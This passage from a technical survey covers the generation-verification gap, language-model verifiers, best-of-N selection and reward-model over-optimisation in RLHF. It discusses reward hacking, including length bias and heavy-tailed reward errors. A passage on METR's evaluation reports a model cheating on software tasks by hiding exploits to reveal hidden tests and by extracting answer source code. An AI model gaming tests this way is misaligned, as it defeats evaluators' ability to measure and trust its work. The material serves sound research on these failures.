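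However, the reinforcement learning run was very short, with 60 updates that each used 8 answers to each of 16 problems, or 7,680 answers in total. The experiment used one small model and one training seed, and its confidence intervals reflect variation between problems, not between training runs. It shows that a short run can add little when the demonstrations are perfect, but a longer run or worse demonstrations could give a different result.

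The slightly clearer gain on unfamiliar variations is consistent with *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, in which Chu and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. They found that reinforcement learning carried over better to changed rules and images, while supervised fine-tuning tended to memorise the training data. A test on familiar problems can therefore understate what a verifier adds. But a gain of a third of a point is very weak evidence for a general rule, and the variations in Sagtani and Garg's test came from the same generator as the training problems.

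### Verifiers for tasks without a single right answer

Perfect demonstrations are harder to define when a request has many acceptable answers. Someone might ask for three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn such a request into a checklist and a learned verifier to judge each item separately. The reward is the fraction of items the answer satisfies, so an answer that meets two of the three requirements scores 2/3.

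Dash and colleagues tested this on IFEval, a benchmark where a program can check whether a model followed instructions. Training with only the learned verifier's judgements raised the score by up to 11.1 points, so a verifier can be useful without being exact. However, this gain does not measure how many demonstrations the verifier replaced.

The checklist helps because independent errors partly cancel. The variance of the reward can be as high as 0.25 with one yes-or-no judgement of the whole answer, but averaging K independent judgements lowers that maximum to 0.25/K. However, a checklist also gives partial credit to answers that fail. If a verifier that judges the whole answer accepts 30% of the answers it should reject, its mean squared error on those answers is 0.30. A checklist with four items, each judged correctly 90% of the time, has an error of 0.11 on an answer that meets one requirement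 and 0.51 on an answer that meets three. The checklist is therefore better than the single judgement at rejecting clear failures but worse at rejecting near misses.

Using the same model as policy and verifier would remove the need for a separate verifier. When Dash and colleagues tried this without safeguards, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps, because the model could raise its reward by approving almost everything. They prevented this by also training the model on judgements known to be correct and by penalising indiscriminate approval.

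## How large the gap is in language models, and where it reverses

Dash and colleagues needed safeguards before one model could serve as both policy and verifier. Other researchers have tested how well language models that weren't trained as verifiers can check answers. They prompt a model to judge its own or another model's finished answers, then measure whether keeping only the approved ones raises accuracy. The results range from large gains to small losses, partly because the models and tasks differ and partly because researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for several different quantities.

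### Filtering a model's own answers

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap as the gain in answer quality from filtering or reweighting a model's answers by a verifier's scores:

gap = average quality after reweighting − average quality before

The generator and the verifier can be the same model. The simplest reweighting is a filter that keeps only the answers the verifier accepts. Weighting each answer by exp(score/β) instead gives the soft-optimal policy, so the definition also covers RLHF with the model's own scores as the reward.

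Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question and 40 are correct. As a verifier, it accepts 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. That leaves 32 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted answers are correct and the gap is 24 points. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain by the largest possible gain, in this case 24/60, or 40%. The relative gap is fairer to strong models, because a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point.

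This gap is an amount of answer quality, and a positive value does not reveal whether checking takes less computation, a shorter description or less data. It also differs from the verifier's accuracy minus the generator's accuracy, as three hypothetical verifiers show:

| Correct before filtering | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verifier's accuracy | Correct after filtering |
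|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 30% | 74% | 64% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 86% | 94% |

The verifier in the middle row accepts or rejects each answer by coin toss. Its judgments are right more often than the generator's answers, but filtering with it does not help. In the bottom row, the model is less accurate at checking than at answering, yet filtering helps. The sign of the gap depends only on whether the verifier accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

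Filtering also requires the model to produce both right and wrong answers to the same question. If a model always answered the same 40% of questions correctly and always got the others wrong, no filter could improve it. Song and colleagues account for this by sampling 128 answers to each question and measuring the gain for each question separately.

### Mathematics, trivia and Sudoku

Song and colleagues tested base models, which are pretrained but not further trained to follow instructions, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. On two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH, the smallest models gained nothing from checking themselves. For larger models, the result depended on the prompt. Asking only for a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" sometimes lowered accuracy even at 32 billion parameters. When the model had to reason first and then give a score out of ten,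 the relative gap rose steadily with the computation used in pretraining. The researchers conjecture that each tenfold increase in computation adds about the same amount to this gap, though the amount differs between families.

The absolute gap showed no such trend, and tests with different generators and verifiers suggest why. The table gives the gain in percentage points on GSM8K for Qwen-2 models, using scores out of ten.

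| Generator | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.64 | 2.36 | 5.06 | 21.60 |
| 1.5B | 0.10 | 2.78 | 3.79 | 15.14 |
| 7B | −1.35 | 1.55 | 1.97 | 5.30 |
| 72B | −3.09 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 2.28 |

Larger verifiers produce larger gains, but larger generators leave fewer mistakes to remove, and those mistakes are harder to spot. When a model checks its own answers, the generator and verifier grow together, so these effects largely cancel. The 72-billion-parameter model gained 2.28 points from judging its own answers, less than the 1.5-billion-parameter model did.

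On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, filtering changed accuracy by less than one percentage point at every model size, although the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model needs the same knowledge to check a fact as to recall it, so checking its answers adds little.

Sudoku, by contrast, should show a gap because a completed puzzle is easy to check, and for the largest models it did. On 288 puzzles with 4 × 4 grids, filtering raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model from 8.8% to 25.8%. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing, although some of them had improved on school mathematics, where complexity theory gives much less reason to expect a gap. Most of the models could not reliably check a completed Sudoku. Song and colleagues suspect, though only after seeing the results, that pretraining data contain many examples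 of people checking mathematics and few of people checking Sudoku.

### Repeated rounds

A developer can fine-tune the model on the answers it accepted and repeat the process. If the verifier in the first example made new, unrelated mistakes each time, accuracy would rise from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. In Song and colleagues' experiments with Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, the gap instead fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of different sizes.

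A verifier that accepts a particular wrong answer once will probably accept it again, so most answers that survive one round will also survive the next. The process adds no outside information that could correct these errors. It also made the answers less varied. Later models were more likely than earlier ones to produce at least one correct answer when given a few attempts per question, but less likely when given many. Song and colleagues suggest that the verifier had rejected rare correct answers, so the model settled on wrong ones for some questions.

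Measuring only the change in accuracy would have overstated the first round's success. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved by more than the filter could explain, because fine-tuning also taught them to write answers in the format the benchmark required.

### Models that check as they write

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that newer models gained least from checking themselves. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models improved somewhat. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, which reason at length before answering, hardly improved, although they were good at checking answers from other model families.

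This seems to contradict the finding that the relative gap grows with pretraining, but Song and colleagues tested older base models. Lu and colleagues propose that reasoning models have already done most of the useful checking by the time they answer. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of answers from the two older families. A model can write "wait" without checking anything, so the count is only indirect evidence. If the explanation is right, a model with a small gap may still be good at checking.

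Another reason for the small gains is that models share mistakes. Lu and colleagues found that the more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers. Verification therefore worked better when the two models came from different families.

Their measure of the gain is the proportion of accepted answers that are correct, minus the generator's accuracy. It needs only one answer per question, so it can show a gain even when no question has both right and wrong answers to choose from. For 144 pairs of models, they compared it with the results of drawing new answers until the verifier accepted one, up to ten times. The two agreed well, so the measure is useful for ranking pairs, but it may overstate how much each pair gains.

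Checking helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual questions, as in Song and colleagues' results. Lu and colleagues also tested matrix multiplication, which has had a quick check since the 1970s, although they describe it as having none. To test whether A × B = C, a computer can multiply both sides by a random list of numbers and compare the results. For matrices with 100 rows and columns, this takes about 30,000 multiplications instead of a million, and a few repetitions catch almost any error. A model that checks a product by recalculating it doesn't benefit from this shortcut.

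### Convincing mistakes

The effect of stronger generators in Song and colleagues' table could have come partly from question difficulty, since a strong model gets only the hard questions wrong. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models as both generators and verifiers on 12 benchmarks. To separate generator strength from question difficulty, they compared how often verifiers rejected wrong answers using only problems that every generator had sometimes answered wrongly.

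Errors by weak generators were still much easier to detect. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Suppose that both generators were correct 40% of the time and that the verifier accepted 90% of each one's correct answers. Filtering would raise accuracy to 65% for the weaker generator and 42% for the stronger one, a difference due entirely to how convincing their mistakes are. In the cases Zhou and colleagues examined, weak models tended to contradict themselves, whereas strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

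Filtering with a verifier can make a weak generator's answers almost as accurate as a strong one's. On a group of fairly easy mathematics problems, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model was 10.3 points more accurate than the 9-billion-parameter one. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference fell to 2.5 points.

On harder problems, verifiers rejected more correct answers, but they did not consistently miss more errors. Zhou and colleagues found cases in which the verifier solved the problem itself, got it wrong, and rejected a correct answer because it differed from its own. A verifier that works this way has to solve the problem in order to check the answer, so it loses the advantage of verification on the problems where help would be most valuable. Using a stronger verifier made little difference on very hard problems or with strong generators, where even GPT-4o was hardly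 more useful than a seven-billion-parameter model.

### When models solve better than they check

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026) reports that language models are often less accurate at verifying solutions than at solving the same tasks, including multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. The models were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they missed small errors in solutions that were otherwise right. They verified more accurately when given explicit criteria.

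This reverses the gap if "gap" means the difference between two accuracies, but it does not contradict Song and colleagues. The model in the bottom row of the first table is right 90% of the time when it answers and 86% when it checks, and filtering still improves its answers. A positive gap on their measure means only that a model's judgement separates its right answers from its wrong ones to some extent, which is possible even if the model is less accurate at checking than at answering.

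The size of the reversal also depends on what kind of wrong answers the test uses. A solution with one altered line is harder to reject than one full of contradictions, so the same model could appear better at checking than solving in one test and worse in another.

Even so, the reversal needs an explanation, since a checker can always ignore the proposed solution and solve the problem itself. On questions with a single right answer, a model that solves 90% of problems would then accept 90% of correct answers, and would accept a wrong answer only if it had made the same mistake. If a model does worse than this, reading the solution has somehow misled it. A plausible cause is fluent reasoning with one small error. That would explain why explicit criteria help, since they direct the model to details it would otherwise overlook.

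### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Facts seem to produce a direct conflict. Song and colleagues found no gap on factual questions, but Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a clear one. They separate three kinds of gap:

- A factual gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it, such as naming the capital of France and confirming that it is Paris.
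- A computational gap arises when a solution takes more work to find than to check, as in the P versus NP question.
- An aesthetic gap is the ability to recognise a quality one cannot produce, such as that of Shakespeare's prose.

They focused on facts because they could control what a model had read and score its answers objectively. They invented 150 facts and wrote each one in ten ways. One was that a medicine called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences, then asked the models either to supply the missing name or to judge a suggested one. The training data contained no questions of either kind.

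As the models learned the facts, verification improved before generation. For a time, they could judge suggested answers well above chance but could produce almost none themselves. With further training, the gap closed for most models, but not for the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss fell steadily throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

Davidson and colleagues then continued training the models on unrelated facts. The models quickly lost the ability to recall the invented facts, but their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher accuracy, so the gap reopened.

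The last phase also started from models that had learned the original facts, but it replaced each answer with a new one. The models began to give the new answer, but when asked to verify, they accepted both the new and old answers. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. The usual gap is reversed for questions about the old answer, because the model produces the right answer but fails to reject the outdated one. The updated sentences never stated that the old answer was now wrong, and real news often omits this too.

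They found similar patterns in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using facts that the internet covers to different degrees. The models were good at both recalling and recognising recent share prices. They could often recognise older basketball scores that they couldn't recall, and they never became reliable at both tasks for winning lottery numbers. On weekly music charts, the models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

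Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it was right half the time. When they gave it scores to check, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, keeping only those it accepted would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%, which is a very large gap by Song and colleagues' definition.

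That assumption is probably false, which may explain most of the apparent conflict. Whatever leads a model to generate a wrong score can also lead it to accept that score, so it is more likely to accept its own error than a score somebody else has altered. Song and colleagues tested models on their own mistakes, while Davidson and colleagues tested them on supplied ones. The amount of training on each fact could also matter, because there is little gap of either kind for facts a model has seen very often or hardly at all. An experiment could separate these causes by asking the models to verify their own wrong answers about the invented facts.

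Davidson and colleagues' first phase is also relevant to the proper-learning hypothesis, because a model needs to see a fact fewer times to recognise it than to recall it. However, recognising a fact means choosing between two verdicts, while recalling it means picking one name from a vast number of possibilities. The result supports the idea that a verifier can take less data to learn than a generator, but human preferences between summaries may not behave like isolated facts.

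### Combining weak verifiers

If dissimilar models share fewer mistakes, a group of different verifiers should do better than one. Song and colleagues found that even different prompts for the same model gave only weakly related judgements, and that keeping answers that passed several checks usually improved the result. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues developed this idea into a method called Weaver in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2026).

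They define the gap in yet another way, as the chance that at least one of K answers is correct minus the chance that the verifier selects a correct one. This measures how much a perfect verifier would improve on the one used, so a better verifier shrinks this gap but enlarges Song and colleagues' gap.

Weaver turns the scores of up to 33 reward models and prompted language models into votes to accept or reject an answer. It discards the least useful of these verifiers and gives more weight to the accurate ones. Measuring their accuracy would normally require many labelled answers, but Weaver estimates it mostly from how often the verifiers agree with each other.

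For example, suppose two verifiers each accept 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and 40% of answers are correct. Each verifier then accepts half of all answers. Both accept the same answer 31% of the time, compared with 25% if their votes were unrelated to correctness, because both tend to accept the correct ones. Comparing many pairs this way gives enough equations to estimate each verifier's accuracy. Weaver needs labels only to estimate the overall proportion of correct answers, and labeling about 1% of the questions is enough.

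It then combines the votes using Bayes' rule. Suppose a weaker verifier accepts 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. If it rejects an answer that the better verifier accepts, the answer has a 59% chance of being correct. If the votes are reversed, the chance is 19%. Counting the votes equally would treat both cases as ties.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The table gives the average accuracy of the selected answers.

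| Method of selection | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| One highly ranked reward model | 72.7% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Weaver closed about 82% of the gap between taking the first answer and choosing one with a perfect verifier. Having the model check its own answers did no better than taking the first one. A plain average of the verifiers also did badly, so most of Weaver's benefit came from how it weighted and selected verifiers, not just from having more of them.

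The method assumes that, once we know whether an answer is correct, one verifier's mistake does not make another's more likely. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that this is often untrue of similar models. If several verifiers make the same mistake, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are. Saad-Falcon and colleagues explore a refinement that groups questions by the observed proportion of correct answers. That proportion is unknown for new questions without labels, so any gain might not carry over to ordinary use.

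Running dozens of large verifiers takes a lot of compute, so the Weaver team trained a model with about 400 million parameters to reproduce the verifiers' combined scores. On held-out questions from a difficult science benchmark, this model kept 98% of Weaver's accuracy. It was less than a hundredth of the generator's size, which fits Swamy and colleagues' claim that judging an answer can require a simpler function than producing one. But it had learned from larger verifiers' judgements of the same kind of question, so the result does not show that a small model could have acquired this skill by itself.

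### Finer scores from one verifier

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves a single verifier by using more of the information in its output. A model that gives scores from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to each score, but the usual method keeps only the most probable one. If the model gives one answer a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and gives another a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, both receive a 5. Averaging the scores by their probabilities gives 4.6 and 4.9, so the second answer ranks higher.

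In one example, a verifier made 100 comparisons between a correct and an incorrect attempt to speed up a database query. With whole-number scores, it scored the correct attempt higher 12 times and tied the two 88 times. With average scores on a scale of 20 levels, it scored the correct attempt higher 77 times and the incorrect one higher 23 times. Breaking the ties at random would have given the correct attempt about 56 wins, so the finer scores contained information about which attempt was correct. Kwok and colleagues also repeat each judgement and average scores for separate criteria, such as whether the output has the required format.

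The method improved accuracy on long tasks in which a model writes and runs code. For Terminal-Bench V2, GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task and Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model from another company, chose among them. Accuracy rose from 83.1% to 86.5%, while a perfect verifier would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the verifier chose among attempts by three models. Accuracy rose from an average of 76.1% to 78.2%, compared with 84.4% for a perfect verifier. The best of the three models scored 76.8% on its own, so the verifier added only 1.4 points to that score.

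The verifier thus recovered 38% of the possible improvement on the first benchmark and 25% on the second, much less than Weaver did on short questions. A direct comparison is unfair because Weaver had up to 33 verifiers and 100 answers to choose from. The attempts in these two benchmarks were also long records of work by strong models, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that strong models' mistakes are the hardest to detect.

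## What happens when the reward model is wrong

Searching only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards does harm when the learned reward leaves out something people care about. RLHF then moves toward a policy that is optimal for the incomplete reward and misses better ones.

Length is the standard example. Suppose the answers in a dataset have 20 to 60 words, every 20 words make one useful point, and people prefer the answer with more points. A reward model can fit these comparisons by giving a score of 1 for every 20 words, which is simpler than judging what the answer says. If a question has only three useful points to make, a 200-word answer has a true reward of at most 3 but scores 10. A 60-word answer that makes all three points scores 3. At β = 1, the soft-optimal policy raises the odds of the long answer against the short one by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100.

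According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), preferred answers in real datasets tend to be longer, so reward models learn length as a proxy for quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between answer length and reward-model score on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. Some of that correlation may reflect real quality, since a longer answer can be better.

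Training directly on the comparisons does not avoid the problem, because DPO policies also learn to write longer answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that models with less capacity extrapolate more strongly from simple features such as length. This complicates the proper-learning hypothesis, in which a preference for simple functions is supposed to reduce the number of comparisons needed. Length is one of the simplest functions of an answer, so the same preference can favor it.

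### When errors only waste effort

Not every error is this harmful. Suppose that the quality of a policy's answers and the verifier's scores jointly follow a normal distribution, with correlation ρ. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove that the answer chosen by best-of-N has an expected quality of

ρ × (expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution)

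in standard deviations above the policy's average. For the proof, they write quality as ρ·P + √(1 − ρ²)·Z, where P is the verifier's score and Z is the part of quality that the score misses. Z is independent of the scores, so choosing the highest score leaves its average at zero.

With 16 answers, the expected maximum is 1.77, so a perfect verifier gains 1.77 standard deviations and a verifier with ρ = 0.5 gains 0.88. In a simulation with 20,000 trials per setting, Reddy M and Karmakar's results stayed within 0.011 standard deviations of the formula. They drew the data from the distribution that the proof assumes, so the simulation confirms the algebra but does not test the formula on real reward models.

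The imperfect verifier can match a perfect one if it has more answers to choose from. For very large N, it needs about N^(1/ρ²) answers to match a perfect verifier with N. For N = 16 and ρ = 0.5, the exact formula gives about 2,900 answers, while the approximation gives 65,536 because it is poor for small N. Errors of this kind waste computation, but drawing more answers always helps.

Reddy M and Karmakar then tested the formula on short computer programs, whose quality they could measure by running them. One verifier used only surface features of the code, and its scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with true quality. With 4,096 candidates, its choices were only 32% as good as a perfect verifier's. In a smaller programming language, the quality of a similar verifier's choices peaked at around 512 candidates and fell almost to the level of a random choice by 2,048.

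The formula can also underestimate how well selection works. A language model judging Python code had a correlation of only 0.12, yet with 32 candidates its choices were 74% as good as the best available. This percentage includes the quality that a random choice would have had, so it overstates a verifier's skill on easy problems. Even so, a single correlation seems to be a poor predictor of how good the selected candidates will be.

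### When the policy moves towards the errors

Selection and training both push towards answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the model's scores are least reliable on such answers. In the length example, the score is accurate for answers of up to 60 words and increasingly wrong for longer ones, and the policy learns to write these longer answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with a reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled comparisons, smaller proxy models learned from the labels, and the researchers optimised policies against the proxies. They could then score any answer with the gold model at little cost. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted these curves to the gold score:

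best-of-N: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Both curves rise, peak and then fall. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-N curve peaks at d = 2.5 (about 1,400 answers) and returns to zero at d = 5. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = 4.5 (a KL divergence of about 20).

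Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the gold score began to fall later. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Independent, normally distributed errors could not have made the gold score fall, so the researchers mostly attribute the fall to answers unlike the training data. They also report seeing policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

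DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the 2024 work on direct alignment found that the reinforcement learning curve also describes how DPO's win rate changes with KL divergence. Over-optimisation can therefore occur without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the measurement with current models and tested how the peak gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their Qwen3 proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M). This formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise.

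This is very slow growth. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is at most

√(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the fraction of possible answers that suit a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is large, multiplying the comparisons by 500, from 600 to 300,000, raises this limit only from 3.8 to 5.2. The formula also implies that a developer should let the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the dataset.

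The theory assumes that each answer's reward is independent of the others, so comparisons give no information about answers outside the dataset. This rules out the generalisation that the proper-learning hypothesis depends on. The measurements do not depend on this assumption, but they are only weak evidence for choosing between the formulas. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as its square root.

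### Rare answers with enormous scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a penalty on KL divergence, which is meant to keep the policy close to the original model, can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error greater than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Very large errors are then rare, but still common enough that the policy can exploit them while incurring only a small penalty.

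For example, suppose the reference policy's answers score above t with probability 1/t², so that one in a million scores above 1,000. A new policy could write such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behave like the reference. Its average score would be at least 10 points higher, with a KL divergence from the reference of only about 0.08. If it instead wrote answers scoring above a million once in 100,000 times, it would still gain at least 10 points, and the divergence would fall to 0.00015. True quality would hardly change, because 99,999 answers in 100,000 would be the same as before.

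With normally distributed errors, this trick requires far too large a KL divergence. The chance of a score 1,000 standard deviations above average is about e^(−500,000), so producing such answers 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 5,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's true quality without limit if errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, and if true quality has no upper limit.

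Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, but it is still vulnerable to errors in the reward model. If these errors have much heavier tails than quality, an answer with an extremely high score almost certainly got it because of error. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under somewhat stronger conditions, the average quality of answers scoring above a threshold falls back to the policy's ordinary average as the threshold rises.

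They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They searched for high-scoring strings and found none worth exploiting. Writing the best one 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

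This is reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality, and newer reward models may have different tails. The theorem also shows only that bad policies with high scores exist, so training may find a better one. Capping the reward rules out this particular failure.

### Programs that check answers

A program that runs tests usually has a maximum reward, since an answer either passes or fails. It also avoids the bias toward length that a reward model can learn from human choices. But it checks only what its author thought to check, so a policy can pass the tests without doing the task.

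METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It considers a model to be cheating if it tries to improve its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

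METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same setup, but it notes that the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect the rate.

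METR used these tests to measure a finished model, not to train it. But if a developer had used the same programs as a reward, training would have rewarded every undetected exploit and made those exploits more common. The programs alone could not tell cheating from success, so METR also had to check how the model had passed.

If a program computes the reward, a programmer can close a loophole once someone finds it. Errors in a learned reward model are harder to fix because there is no single line of code to correct, and changing the model to fix one error can introduce others.

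### Limiting the distance

A KL penalty is the most common precaution. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early. It limited how far policies moved from their starting point, but at a given KL divergence it raised only the proxy score, not the gold score. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Stopping early is still useful if the developer knows when quality peaks. In these experiments the gold model's scores showed the peak, but in ordinary training the only score available at every step is the reward model's, which keeps rising past the peak.

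### Ensembles and corrections

An ensemble is a group of reward models, usually trained on the same comparisons with different random choices. If one model mistakenly scores an answer 5 and two others score it 1, taking the lowest score removes the mistake. If all three have learned to reward length, they will all give a long answer a 5. Consistent with this, Aouad and colleagues cite Coste and colleagues (2024), who found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

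Developers can also try to remove a known bias, such as a preference for longer answers, but this is difficult. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two corrections for length, one that balances the lengths in the dataset and one that separates length from the rest of the score. Both reduced the correlation between score and length, but they lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. The paper also argues that correcting one bias redirects optimisation towards others, such as agreeing with the user. In *One Bias After Another*, a correction to one reward model raised its correlation with length from 0.37 to 0.44. For direct methods, the 2024 work found that penalising length did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

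### Pessimistic training

Pessimistic methods assume the worst about answers that the data do not cover. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu and colleagues (2023) that a policy trained on the most likely reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate of the reward succeeds, provided the dataset covers the right answers.

But Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that keeping a policy closer to the reference during DPO led to more over-optimization in later online training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of β, which sets the strength of this constraint. They then trained each version online against an ensemble of three reward models and measured its accuracy on school mathematics problems. Their measure of damage, which adds up the periods when the proxy score outgrew the true one, rose from 31.1 to 43.0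 and then 145.8 as β increased.

The evidence for this effect is weak. With only three settings, the damage would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The penalty in the online stage also grew with β, so the runs differed in more than their offline training. The results also don't fit the proposed cause, that conservative training makes a policy's answers less varied. The three policies were almost equally random before online training, and the proof in the appendix shows that a higher β makes the optimal policy more random.

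The damage measure may also make the least conservative policy look safe because of one poor starting measurement. Sahoo and colleagues divide each score by its starting value, then count any negative difference between the proxy and true scores as no damage. For the least conservative policy, which had the lowest β, the difference reached −3 million, roughly what their formula would give if the measured accuracy had started at zero and later reached 36%. The experiment is a reason to test pessimistic methods before relying on them, but it does not establish that they increase over-optimisation.

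### Retraining on fresh answers

The most direct remedy is to label the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model on them. New labels from people or programs add information that a frozen reward model cannot, and they cover the kinds of answers the policy now gives.

Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model. If a developer divides a run of total distance d into k equal rounds and retrains the reward model before each, the final gold score should rise by b · d · log k. In the earlier example, with b = 0.4 and d = 4.5, two rounds would add 1.2 to a peak of 1.8. The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which they did not test.

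*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining on AlpacaFarm, a simulated benchmark. Over-optimisation tended to decrease with each round, though the gains became smaller. Restarting each round from the base policy worked reliably but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that started from other points often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, so improving the reward model does not necessarily fix a policy that has already over-optimised an earlier one.

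Reddy M and Karmakar compared sources of fresh labels. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write Python programs for 400 steps, using a deliberately simple reward model. In two runs, they refitted the reward model every 25 steps on 10% of the recent answers. The table gives scores out of 1. The true scores come from running the programs.

| Source of reward | Final reward score | Highest true score | Final true score |
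|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 0.615 | 0.617 | 0.063 |
| Refitted on a language model's judgements | 0.530 | 0.635 | 0.288 |
| Refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.665 | 0.397 |
| Test results for every answer | 0.460 | 0.687 | 0.460 |

With the frozen reward model, the policy ended up writing useless fragments of about 17 tokens. Refitting the reward model on test results kept most of the performance achieved by testing every answer. However, these are single runs. The true score also fell from its peak even when every reward came from a real test, so over-optimisation of a learned reward cannot explain the whole decline in the other runs.

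Fresh labels also do not reliably show when a reward model is failing. Reddy M and Karmakar expected the model's errors on newly tested answers to track the difference between its scores and the true scores, but the rank correlation was only 0.06.

Choosing which answers to label may reduce the number of labels needed. In the experiments with short programs, 300 labels on answers the verifier selected were more useful than 3,000 on random candidates. This advantage disappeared on real Python code, and Reddy M and Karmakar could not explain why.

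The quality of the labels mattered too. The language model's judgements differed from the test results by an average of 0.32 on the same scale, and the reward model was trained on those errors. Summaries and most other writing have no such test, so the fresh labels have to come from people, who can also be misled.

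## Whether people can judge answers they could not have written

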